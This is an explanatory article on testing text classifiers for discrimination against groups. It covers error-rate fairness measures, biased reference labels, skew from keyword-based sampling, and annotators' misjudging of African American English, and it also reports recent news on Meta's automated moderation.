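# Testing text classifiers for discrimination when the labels are themselves biased

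## What a fairness test of a text classifier compares

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as hateful or harmless, or angry or calm. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human reviewer, and researchers use them to measure how much hatred or anger circulates online. Developers usually start with a language model, which has learned patterns of language from a large amount of text, and train it further on examples that people have labeled.

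A classifier that is accurate overall can still make many errors for some people. Fairness testing looks for errors that disproportionately affect a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, gender or religion, on which laws widely prohibit discrimination. The usual test runs the classifier on a set of texts, counts its errors for each group and compares the rates. Counting errors requires correct answers to compare against, and for hate, abuse or emotion these are normally the judgments of people who read the texts. If those people judged some groups' texts more harshly than others', the answers used to count errors contain the bias that the test is meant to detect.

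### From a post to a cell in a table

Suppose a woman posts on a social network that a stranger on the bus called her a slur, and she spells out the slur. A research team building a test set searches for posts that contain slurs, because hateful posts are rare, and finds hers. Her post is hate-adjacent, meaning that it shares words or topics with hate speech but is not necessarily hateful. Posts with reclaimed slurs or ordinary profanity are often called hate-adjacent too.

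The team asks three annotators to label the post without showing them the conversation around it. Two label it hateful and one labels it harmless. The team uses the majority answer as the reference label, against which it judges a classifier's output right or wrong. The classifier then gives the post a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team flags every post that scores above 0.5, so it flags this one.

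Each post in the test set now has a reference label and a prediction, which together place it in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier leaves the post |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: hateful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Reference label: harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The woman's post counts as a success in the top left cell, although she was reporting abuse and removing her post would be a mistake. If the classifier had scored it at 0.2 and left it alone, the tester would have recorded a false negative. The matrix shows only where the classifier's judgment and the label agree or disagree. The table for an emotion classifier is the same, with "angry" and "not angry" in place of "hateful" and "harmless".

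### Authors and targets

A fairness test can concern the author group, which wrote the text, or the target group, which the text mentions or attacks. For example, a test for author groups might check whether a classifier is too harsh on posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. A test for target groups might check whether the classifier overlooks abuse of Muslims.

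The two kinds of error cause different harms. In *Your fairness may vary*, a study of more than a dozen language models on toxic text, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) describe a false positive as close to censorship, and as a particular concern when it reduces minority voices in online conversation. A false negative leaves abuse in place, and the people it attacks may feel threatened or disrespected. False positives therefore mostly harm authors and false negatives mostly harm targets, but because people often write about their own group, both can harm the same community. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, quotes the advocacy group GLAAD's warning that moderation systems can "fail to curb harassment and wrongly suppress legitimate LGBTQ content". In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) point to growing evidence that moderation tools are worse at detecting hateful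 communication when it is directed at specific identities.

Most test sets can be used only to test how a classifier treats texts about a group, because nobody knows who wrote the texts. Baldini and colleagues give this as a reason for grouping texts by content. A comment belongs to their "religion" group if it mentions any religion, and to the complementary group if it doesn't. They used such broad groups partly because most finer ones, such as comments that mention Jews, made up well under 1% of the data, and partly because the finer groups overlap. In one of their two test sets, 40% of the comments that mention men also mention women. Grouping by mention is practical, but it puts a Muslim's post about Ramadan and a stranger's attack on Muslims into one group, so a low error rate on texts about a group is no evidence that the classifier treats texts by its members well.

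### Error rates and two definitions of fairness

Most fairness measures start from two rates, which the tester computes separately for each group:

- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of texts labelled harmless that the classifier flags anyway.
- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of texts labelled hateful that the classifier flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is one minus this.

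Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, built the criterion of equalised odds out of these rates. Write Y for the reference label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless), Ŷ for the classifier's decision (1 for flagged) and A for the group. Equalised odds then requires, for any two groups a and b,

Equalized odds, one test of fairness, compares how often a classifier predicts the positive class for texts associated with groups a and b that have the same label. The classifier satisfies it if P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1, where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the group and Y is the label.

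With y = 0 this is equality of FPR, and with y = 1 it is equality of TPR. Demographic parity is an older and simpler requirement, which leaves Y out:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Demographic parity requires only that the classifier flag the same share of each group's texts. An invented example with two author groups shows how a classifier can meet one of the two criteria and fail the other.

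| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the test set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled hateful | 200 | 100 |
| Labelled hateful and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Labelled harmless | 800 | 900 |
| Labelled harmless and flagged | 80 | 45 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 5% |
| Share of all posts flagged | 24% | 12.5% |

The classifier catches hateful posts equally well in both groups, but it is twice as likely to flag a harmless post from group A as one from the other group, so it fails equalised odds on the FPR. Baldini and colleagues measure this failure by the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, which here is 5 percentage points. Other researchers average the two gaps, which would give 2.5 points for the same classifier, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also lists a "false positive equality difference" and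 a "false negative equality difference" among the standard measures.

If the developers improve the classifier until it flags only 40 of group A's 800 harmless posts, the FPR is 5% in both groups and equalised odds holds. Demographic parity still fails, because the classifier flags 200 posts from group A and 125 from group B. This remaining gap comes entirely from the labels, since group A has twice as many posts labelled hateful. To close it, the developers would have to let more of group A's hateful posts through or flag more of group B's harmless ones.

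Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. The first concerns decisions such as loans, where parity lets a bank pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. A platform could likewise pass the test while removing hateful posts from one group and harmless posts from another. Their second objection is that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If one group does default more often, or post more hate, a classifier that is always right flags the groups at different rates. Equalised odds, the criterion they propose, always allows a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y), which they count as one of its main advantages.

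Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalised odds that requires equal rates of the favourable outcome only among people who deserve it. In lending, those are the people who would repay. In moderation, the favourable outcome for an author is that a harmless post stays up, so equal opportunity for authors means equal FPR. A group targeted by harmful posts would sooner ask for equal TPR. Equalised odds requires both, but two advocates could ask for "equal opportunity" from the same classifier, one meaning equal FPR and the other equal TPR.

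### Measures for texts that mention an identity

FPR and TPR depend on the cut-off, which was 0.5 in the bus example. Many classifiers return only a score, and each customer picks a cut-off for its own site. A gap that is small at 0.5 may be large at 0.8. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measures that need no cut-off. The paper came from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation.

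Borkan and colleagues start with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1.0 means that some cut-off separates the two kinds perfectly, while 0.5 means that the score ranks them no better than chance. They split the test set by label and by whether a text mentions a given identity, and call the texts that do not mention it the background. They then compute the AUC on three combinations of the resulting groups.

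| Measure | Harmless texts come from | Toxic texts come from | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | texts that mention the identity | texts that mention the identity | confusion between toxic and harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | texts that mention the identity | the background | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | texts that mention the identity | false negatives for the group |

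They tried the measures on about 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, which they generated from templates with 50 identity terms. For the word "homosexual", Perspective's first toxicity model had a nearly perfect subgroup AUC of 0.98 and BNSP AUC of 1.0. Its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" in it outscored a toxic sentence without the word in 57 of every 100 pairs. The model ranked sentences within the group well but scored the whole group too high. The developers then added training examples to even out how often such words appeared in toxic comments, and a later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91 for "homosexual". For "gay", the figure rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

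An AUC registers a shift only when it puts texts in the wrong order. For smaller shifts Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For harmless texts it is

½ − P(a background text scores higher than a text that mentions the identity).

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. In the later Perspective model, the word "black" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and a gap of 0.32. Harmless sentences with the word therefore outscored harmless sentences without it about 82 times in 100, but they still scored below toxic ones. Whether this shift matters depends on how the scores are used. A site that removes only the highest-scoring comments may be unaffected, while one that sorts comments by score would move harmless comments containing the word down the page.

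The same team also released 1.8 million real comments with crowd workers' toxicity labels. Workers had also marked which identities 450,000 of the comments referred to, which catches phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss. Both versions of the classifier looked worse on these comments than on the templates, and again tended to call harmless mentions toxic, especially for groups often attacked online. *HateXplain* (2020), another team's dataset of posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab, applies the same measures to ten communities and merges the results into one score with a power mean, a kind of average that can give extra weight to the worst-served groups.

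### What the measures take for granted

Every formula above except the one for demographic parity treats the reference label, Y, as the truth. FPR and TPR divide by the number of texts with a given label, equalised odds compares those rates, and the AUC measures group texts by label before comparing scores.

Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage of equalised odds that a classifier with Ŷ = Y satisfies it. Their Y is a true outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted, which a bank can look up. When Y is the majority vote of three annotators, a classifier with Ŷ = Y reproduces their mistakes. If they mark harmless posts in African American English (AAE) as hateful, the classifier does too, and it still passes with an FPR of zero and a TPR of 100% in every group. A classifier that labelled those posts correctly would do worse on the same test. Demographic parity avoids this problem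 because it needs no labels, but it measures only the difference in flagging rates. Someone still has to judge whether the texts warranted that difference, and the rates also depend on which texts the team collected.

Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of reliable labels "doesn't hold in all use cases". They try to reduce the problem by using template sentences whose labels are correct by construction and many ratings for each real comment. The templates help with the narrow question of single identity words. The extra ratings help less, because they average out individual mistakes but not misreadings that most raters share.

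Whether label errors are random or biased matters for a fairness test. Random error affects all groups alike, as when tired annotators hit the wrong key on 5% of texts, regardless of who wrote them. Label bias is error that differs systematically between groups. If annotators wrongly mark 3% of one group's harmless posts as hateful and 12% of another's, the labels are unfair even before a classifier is trained or tested on them. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, make this distinction for criminal justice data, where a risk score that looks fair when compared with arrest records can be unfair as a predictor of actual offences.

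Legitimate disagreement between annotators is a third case. Two annotators can read a harsh attack on a religion's doctrine carefully and understand it, yet one takes it as hatred of the religion's believers and the other as criticism of ideas. An arrest record is a proxy for a fact, whether the person committed the offence, but there may be no underlying fact that settles whether a comment is toxic, a category that Borkan and colleagues themselves call subjective. A majority vote still turns the split into a single label, and the tester then counts the minority's reading as an error.

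It is impossible to tell from the finished labels alone which of these is happening. In the Jigsaw comments, raters found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality. People do attack gay men and lesbians online, so part of that difference is surely real. Another part may come from raters reacting to the topic. The percentages are consistent with either explanation, but a fairness test that uses these labels assumes the difference is real.

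### Fairness testing in 2026

Researchers still skip fairness tests more often than they run them. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported what their models cost to run. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

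Platforms are automating more of their moderation decisions. In March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts, and Meta said it was testing the systems "to protect against bias". According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, AI was doing half of the company's content review by late June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted language models to take over more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

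*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts a *Guardian* report of 25 November in which some Meta employees said that the company's new moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. It had given the same two figures in June.

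The employees' complaint and Meta's reply could both be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages over everyone. Suppose 5 of every 100 mistakes by human reviewers affect speakers of one language. Mistakes affecting them could double to 10 while everyone else's fell from 95 to 77, and the total would still be down 13%. Only error rates for each group would rule this out, and Meta's two statements include none. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, calls for continual testing on the users most at risk. EFF wants regular bias audits with special attention to languages for which little data exists. According to leaked Meta documents that EFF cites, now several years old, the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, while its systems often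 missed hate speech. That figure is hard to interpret without a confusion matrix. It could be the share of all nonviolent posts that the filters deleted, which would be an almost unbelievably high FPR, or the share of deleted posts that were nonviolent, which is a different measure.

An audit of Meta's new systems would also need reference labels to check the models' decisions against. According to The Decoder, the models learn from the past decisions of human reviewers. If the auditors took their reference labels from those same reviewers, they would count any errors the models had learned from the reviewers as correct decisions.

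## How the choice of texts skews a test set

A research team's choice of texts can distort a fairness test even when every label is correct, because an error rate applies only to the kind of text in the test set. This skew is called source bias. It depends on which platform and search terms the team used and whose posts it happened to find.

### Why collectors avoid random samples

A test set of randomly chosen posts contains little abuse, because abuse makes up a tiny share of what people write. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the type of abuse. At 1%, a team that pays three annotators to read each of 10,000 random tweets gets about 100 abusive tweets from 30,000 judgments. If a tenth of those tweets attack Muslims, the team has ten from which to estimate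 how often a classifier misses abuse of Muslims, and one changed prediction would move that estimate by 10 percentage points.

Collectors therefore raise the share of abuse before annotation starts. Some search for posts by keyword or topic and label only the results, a method that the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* calls topic-biased sampling. Others take a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive, which the survey calls boosted random sampling.

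### Searching by keyword or topic

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They then looked through the results for terms that often appeared in hateful tweets and for especially prolific users. Of their final 17 queries, a few were slurs, but others named a topic, such as "islam terrorism", "gamergate" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Over two months they retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. They did not adjust these proportions because they wanted realistic data, but 32% of the labelled tweets were racist or sexist, more than ten times the highest share of abuse that Founta and colleagues estimate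 for Twitter.

Waseem and Hovy point out that the search also finds harmless uses of the same words, such as a tweet against a ban on Muslims entering a country. These tweets are useful because a classifier has to tell harmless uses from harmful ones. But all the harmless tweets match a query or come from the same few conversations, so the set contains almost none of the ordinary chatter that makes up most of a deployed classifier's input.

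Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase. The search returned tweets from 33,458 users. The researchers downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of the terms. Three or more crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, count 24,783 tweets in this dataset. Of these, 19,190 (77%) are labelled offensive and only 1,430 (6%) are labelled hate speech. All but 220 of the 24,783 tweets contain a slur or a swear word.

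Hatebase's list was a poor guide to hatred because many people use the listed words casually. Davidson and colleagues mention African Americans who use a reclaimed form of a racial slur in everyday conversation, people who quote rap lyrics, and teenagers who shout homophobic slurs while playing video games. Their method oversamples such people in two ways. Frequent users of the words are more likely to turn up in the first search, and once their timelines are in the pool, they have far more tweets that qualify for the final sample, possibly hundreds for someone who uses the words daily. This oversampling matters for dialect because *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, a 2019 study of five Twitter datasets, found that classifiers trained on them label tweets in AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates.

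Choosing test posts by keyword search can skew a fairness test, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of group A's harmless posts contain a keyword, compared with 2% of group B's. A classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts with a keyword and 1% of those without, no matter who wrote them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts on the platform | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless posts with a listed word | 10,000 | 2,000 |
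| Flagged, with a listed word | 3,000 | 600 |
| Flagged, without a listed word | 900 | 980 |
| FPR on the whole platform | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| FPR in a test set collected by keyword | 30% | 30% |

On the platform, the classifier is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless post from group A as one from group B. This gap comes from how often each group uses the listed words, so it disappears in the keyword test set, where every post contains one. Even though the annotators made no mistakes, the test set hides the gap and makes the classifier look far worse for both groups than it is.

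### Enriching a random sample

Founta and colleagues tried to include more ordinary tweets. Over eleven days in spring 2017, they collected 32 million tweets from a public feed that carried about 1% of Twitter's traffic, then removed spam, plain retweets and tweets that were not in English. Of the 80,000 tweets in their final set, 87.5% are a random sample of what remained. They chose the other 12.5% from tweets that a sentiment program rated strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

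The enrichment yielded many more abusive tweets than random sampling did. When 10,000 tweets from each part were pooled, abusive tweets from the enriched part made up about 35% of the pool, while abusive and hateful tweets from the random part together made up about 4%.

A test set that combines a random sample with tweets selected for offensive words is still skewed, but less so. The random part contains football scores and complaints about the weather, so a tester can check whether a classifier wrongly flags them as abusive. But much of the abuse comes from the selected part, so it contains offensive words. A hateful tweet in polite language could enter the set only by chance, through the random part.

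### A classifier that learned to flag football

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured how much the collection method matters. They trained and tested the same simple classifier on six datasets, three collected by topic and three by enriching a random sample. They scored it by macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes missed texts and false alarms in both the abusive and the harmless class.

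The classifier scored between 83 and 88 on the enriched sets, where most of the abusive texts contained an openly abusive word. Abuse without such words is harder to detect, and the score fell to about 71 on two of the topic-based sets, where such abuse was common. The classifier still scored 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's set, although more than half of the abusive tweets in it contained no word from the researchers' list of abusive terms.

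Waseem and Hovy's data set contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators and few harmless tweets on the subject. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked its words by how strongly they were associated with abuse, "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer" ranked highest. In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten were all insults, slurs and swear words. Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data on 500 new random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but a manual check found that at most 5% were abusive, so its false positive rate on these tweets was at least 68%.

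They also removed 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, and its score dropped from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 query words instead lowered it to 76.3. Together, the topic and query words make up about 0.2% of the dataset's vocabulary. Some of the original score had come from recognising what the collectors had searched for.

Authorship was even more lopsided. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning the habits of three people. The sample is therefore effectively much smaller than it looks. The TPR on nearly 2,000 racist tweets measures how well the classifier detects one person's racism, and gives little idea of how well it would detect anyone else's.

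The six datasets came from different platforms, so some of the differences between them may have been due to the platform rather than the collection method. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) tested this by applying both methods to the same sources, in samples of 20,000 posts. On Wikipedia comments, the F1 for abusive posts was 66 with the enriched method and 52 with a topic search. On comments from news sites, it was 34 and 29. Topic samples were again harder to classify, but the gap between the two sources was larger than the gap between the methods, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more. Their result weakens the general comparison across the six datasets. It does not affect the football result, which came from testing one classifier directly on new tweets.

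### Identity words that appear mostly in insults

A dataset can acquire a similar skew without anyone searching for a topic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Their toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". To find out why, they compared how often each of 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then nearly six in ten comments containing the word were toxic. The classifier had seen too few harmless uses of the word to learn that it isn't an insult in itself.

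As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples of the worst-affected terms. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough that texts containing each term were toxic as often as texts in the whole dataset. They balanced texts of different lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 labelled samples found that 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to see whether any extra data would have helped.

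They tested all three versions on template sentences like those in Borkan and colleagues' study, such as "I am a [term]" and "I hate all [term]", and computed the false positive equality difference:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPRₜ is the false positive rate on sentences with the term t and FPR is the rate on all the sentences. A perfectly even classifier would score zero. The original model scored 74.13, the random control 77.72 and the rebalanced model 52.94, a drop of 29% from the original. The corresponding difference for false negatives also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. So the choice of texts had caused a good part of the problem, and a fairly small number of well-chosen texts reduced it. Much of the unevenness remained, even on these simple sentences.

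### Why a held-out split repeats the skew

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-out split, a random portion of the collection kept out of training. This can expose a classifier that has merely memorised its training texts, but it doesn't protect against skew, because both portions come from the same search. If "football" appears almost only in sexist tweets in the training portion, it does so in the test portion too, and a classifier that treats the word as a sign of sexism gets those tweets right. Breaking the errors down by group or topic helps little when the test portion contains hardly any harmless tweets about football that the classifier could get wrong.

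Dixon and colleagues' results show that a standard test can completely miss the problem. On an ordinary held-out set of 31,866 comments, the original model had an AUC of 0.960 and the rebalanced one 0.959, so anyone choosing between them by AUC would have had no reason to prefer the rebalanced model, even though it was fairer.

Testing on a different dataset reveals more. According to Yin and Zubiaga, the macro-averaged F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points when researchers move a classifier from its own dataset to another. In Wiegand and colleagues' experiments, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data scored between 53 and 62 on the other five sets, while the one trained on Founta and colleagues' data still scored 85 on Wikipedia comments. Some of any such drop comes from different definitions of abuse rather than skew. A second dataset also can't expose a skew it shares with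 the first, which is a serious limitation because the field has so few standard datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 datasets and found that three dominate research.

### Platform, language and country

Most hate speech datasets draw their texts from Twitter. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 datasets in eight languages and found that 44 came from Twitter alone, including 11 of the 12 Arabic ones. English accounted for 39% of the datasets, down from 100% in 2016, as researchers built more datasets in other languages.

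A dataset's language is a poor guide to which countries its authors come from. Tonneau and colleagues used location tags or the place named in a user's profile to work out where tweet authors in the English, Arabic and Spanish datasets came from. Most of the authors they could locate came from the United States and Britain for English, Jordan for Arabic, and Chile and Spain for Spanish. These countries made up a much larger share of the located authors than of the languages' speakers or of Facebook and Instagram users. The evidence for English is weak, since the team could locate authors for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, against 52% for Arabic.

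An author's country matters because the same word can be an insult in one place and not in another. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain, but Tonneau and colleagues note that people in Pakistan use it as a neutral abbreviation. A test set with few Pakistani authors has few harmless uses of the word, so it can't be used to check whether a classifier wrongly flags them. Researchers who built Arabic and Spanish sets usually chose to focus on a particular country. Those who built English sets mostly ignored country and did not report where their authors or annotators came from.

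A developer who lacks data in one language can train a classifier on data in another, but it often does worse than one trained on the target language. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned an open language model, LLaMA-3-8B, on hate speech data in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The English model had an F1 of 96 in English, 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while models trained on French, Spanish or German scored between 90 and 94 in their own language. Transfer between distant languages was much worse, with the Bengali model scoring 42 in German and the Chinese model 38 in Arabic. However, the Arabic and Indonesian models both did better in Persian than the Persian model.

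Similarity between languages predicted transfer better than any other factor Bokaei and colleagues measured. After reading examples, they suggest that shared culture also plays a part, but they present this as a hypothesis. Each language also came with its own dataset, so differences in platform, period and definition may account for some of the pattern. The researchers balanced most of the test sets to about half hate speech, which makes languages easier to compare but gives little idea of how many false alarms the models would raise on a real platform. The high scores within a language also come from held-out splits, which have the weakness described above. Even so, the study shows that a good result in English is weak evidence about a classifier's errors in other languages.

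### When enriched sampling is defensible

Founta and colleagues defend enrichment by arguing that a purely random sample would have contained too little abuse to yield useful results. They are right about the false negative rate, and the problem is worst for small groups. Suppose a classifier catches about 80% of the abuse aimed at some group, and a tester wants to know this figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The tester needs about 250 abusive texts aimed at the group. If 1% of posts are abusive and a tenth of the abuse targets the group, finding that many would require labeling about 250,000 random posts. If testers insisted on random samples, they would in practice never measure whether a classifier protects small groups.

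Estimating the FPR doesn't require enrichment, because harmless posts are plentiful in any random sample. If 1,000 of them come from one group and the classifier wrongly flags about 5%, the tester can estimate that group's FPR to within about 1.4 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to estimate the FPR on random posts and the TPR on enriched ones. A mixed set like Founta and colleagues' allows this if the tester knows how each post was selected.

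Even then, the TPR applies only to the kinds of abuse that the enrichment can find. If a team knows each post's chance of selection, it can give more weight to kinds of post that the search under-sampled, but weighting cannot correct for the absence of posts that had no chance of selection. Davidson and colleagues' classifier tended to label hateful tweets harmless when they contained no slurs or swear words, and a search for listed words finds few such tweets. A test set built from such a search will probably overstate how much abuse a classifier catches, especially for groups whose attackers avoid the listed words.

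## How annotators' dialect knowledge, identity and beliefs shift labels

A fairness test is misleading, even with well-chosen texts, if annotators misjudge one group's writing more often than another's. The best-known evidence that they do concerns African American English (AAE). In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way to say "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the same error in the human labels used to train such classifiers.

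### Dialect in two Twitter datasets

Sap and colleagues examined two datasets, one from Davidson and colleagues and one from Founta and colleagues. Neither records the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) and the probability that it is in "White-aligned" English.

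They then measured the correlation between the AAE probability and each label, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.42 with "offensive", −0.41 with "neither" and only −0.06 with "hate speech". In Founta and colleagues' data, it was 0.355 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Annotators in both projects gave the milder of the two negative labels much more often to tweets that looked like AAE.

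These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson and colleagues searched for listed slurs and swear words, which may have brought in a different mix of tweets from AAE speakers than from others. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. They also checked whether single words were responsible, and almost all the correlations remained when they left out the tweets containing any one word. The exception was "hateful" in Founta and colleagues' data, where the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing two forms of a reclaimed slur, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

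Next they trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. For each label, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tweets without that label to which the classifier wrongly assigned it.

| Dataset and measure | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: FPR for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues: FPR for "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
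| Davidson and colleagues: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta and colleagues: FPR for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues: FPR for "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta and colleagues: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier was five times as likely to call an AAE tweet offensive as a White-aligned one. For "hate speech", it wrongly flagged White-aligned tweets more often, so reporting only that label would have suggested that it was harsher on them. Its accuracy was also higher on AAE tweets, because the annotators had labelled nearly all of them offensive and the classifier usually agreed. It got 5.7% of AAE tweets wrong overall and wrongly flagged 46.3% of those not labelled offensive, so at most about an eighth of AAE tweets lacked the label. If annotators wrongly labelled some of the rest offensive, the classifier's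 agreement with them counted as correct, and the 46.3% does not cover those tweets.

The pattern also appeared when Sap and colleagues used self-reported race instead of estimated dialect. They ran the same classifier on tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. It gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White authors. This comparison needs no labels for the new tweets, but like demographic parity, it can't show how much of the difference reflects how offensive the tweets actually were.

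### Telling annotators about the author

An annotator who doesn't know AAE might judge a tweet differently after learning that it is in AAE. To test this, Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The control group saw only the text, a second group saw the text and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group judged each tweet, answering whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The means below count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, and cover only the AAE tweets.

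| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offensive to you: "yes" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered the mean for "offensive to anyone" from 0.55 to 0.44, which is far more than chance would explain. Only the information about race significantly changed the workers' own reactions.

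The reason the ratings fell is less clear. The instructions for both informed groups also described certain words, including a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass", as harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may have just followed this advice, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of knowing about the author. Sap and colleagues also suggest that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may hold back from calling a Black author's tweet offensive. About 75% of the workers were White, so the results are a poor guide to how Black annotators would respond. There was also no panel of AAE speakers whose reading could serve as a standard. The experiment is good evidence that a few lines of context change the labels, but weaker evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

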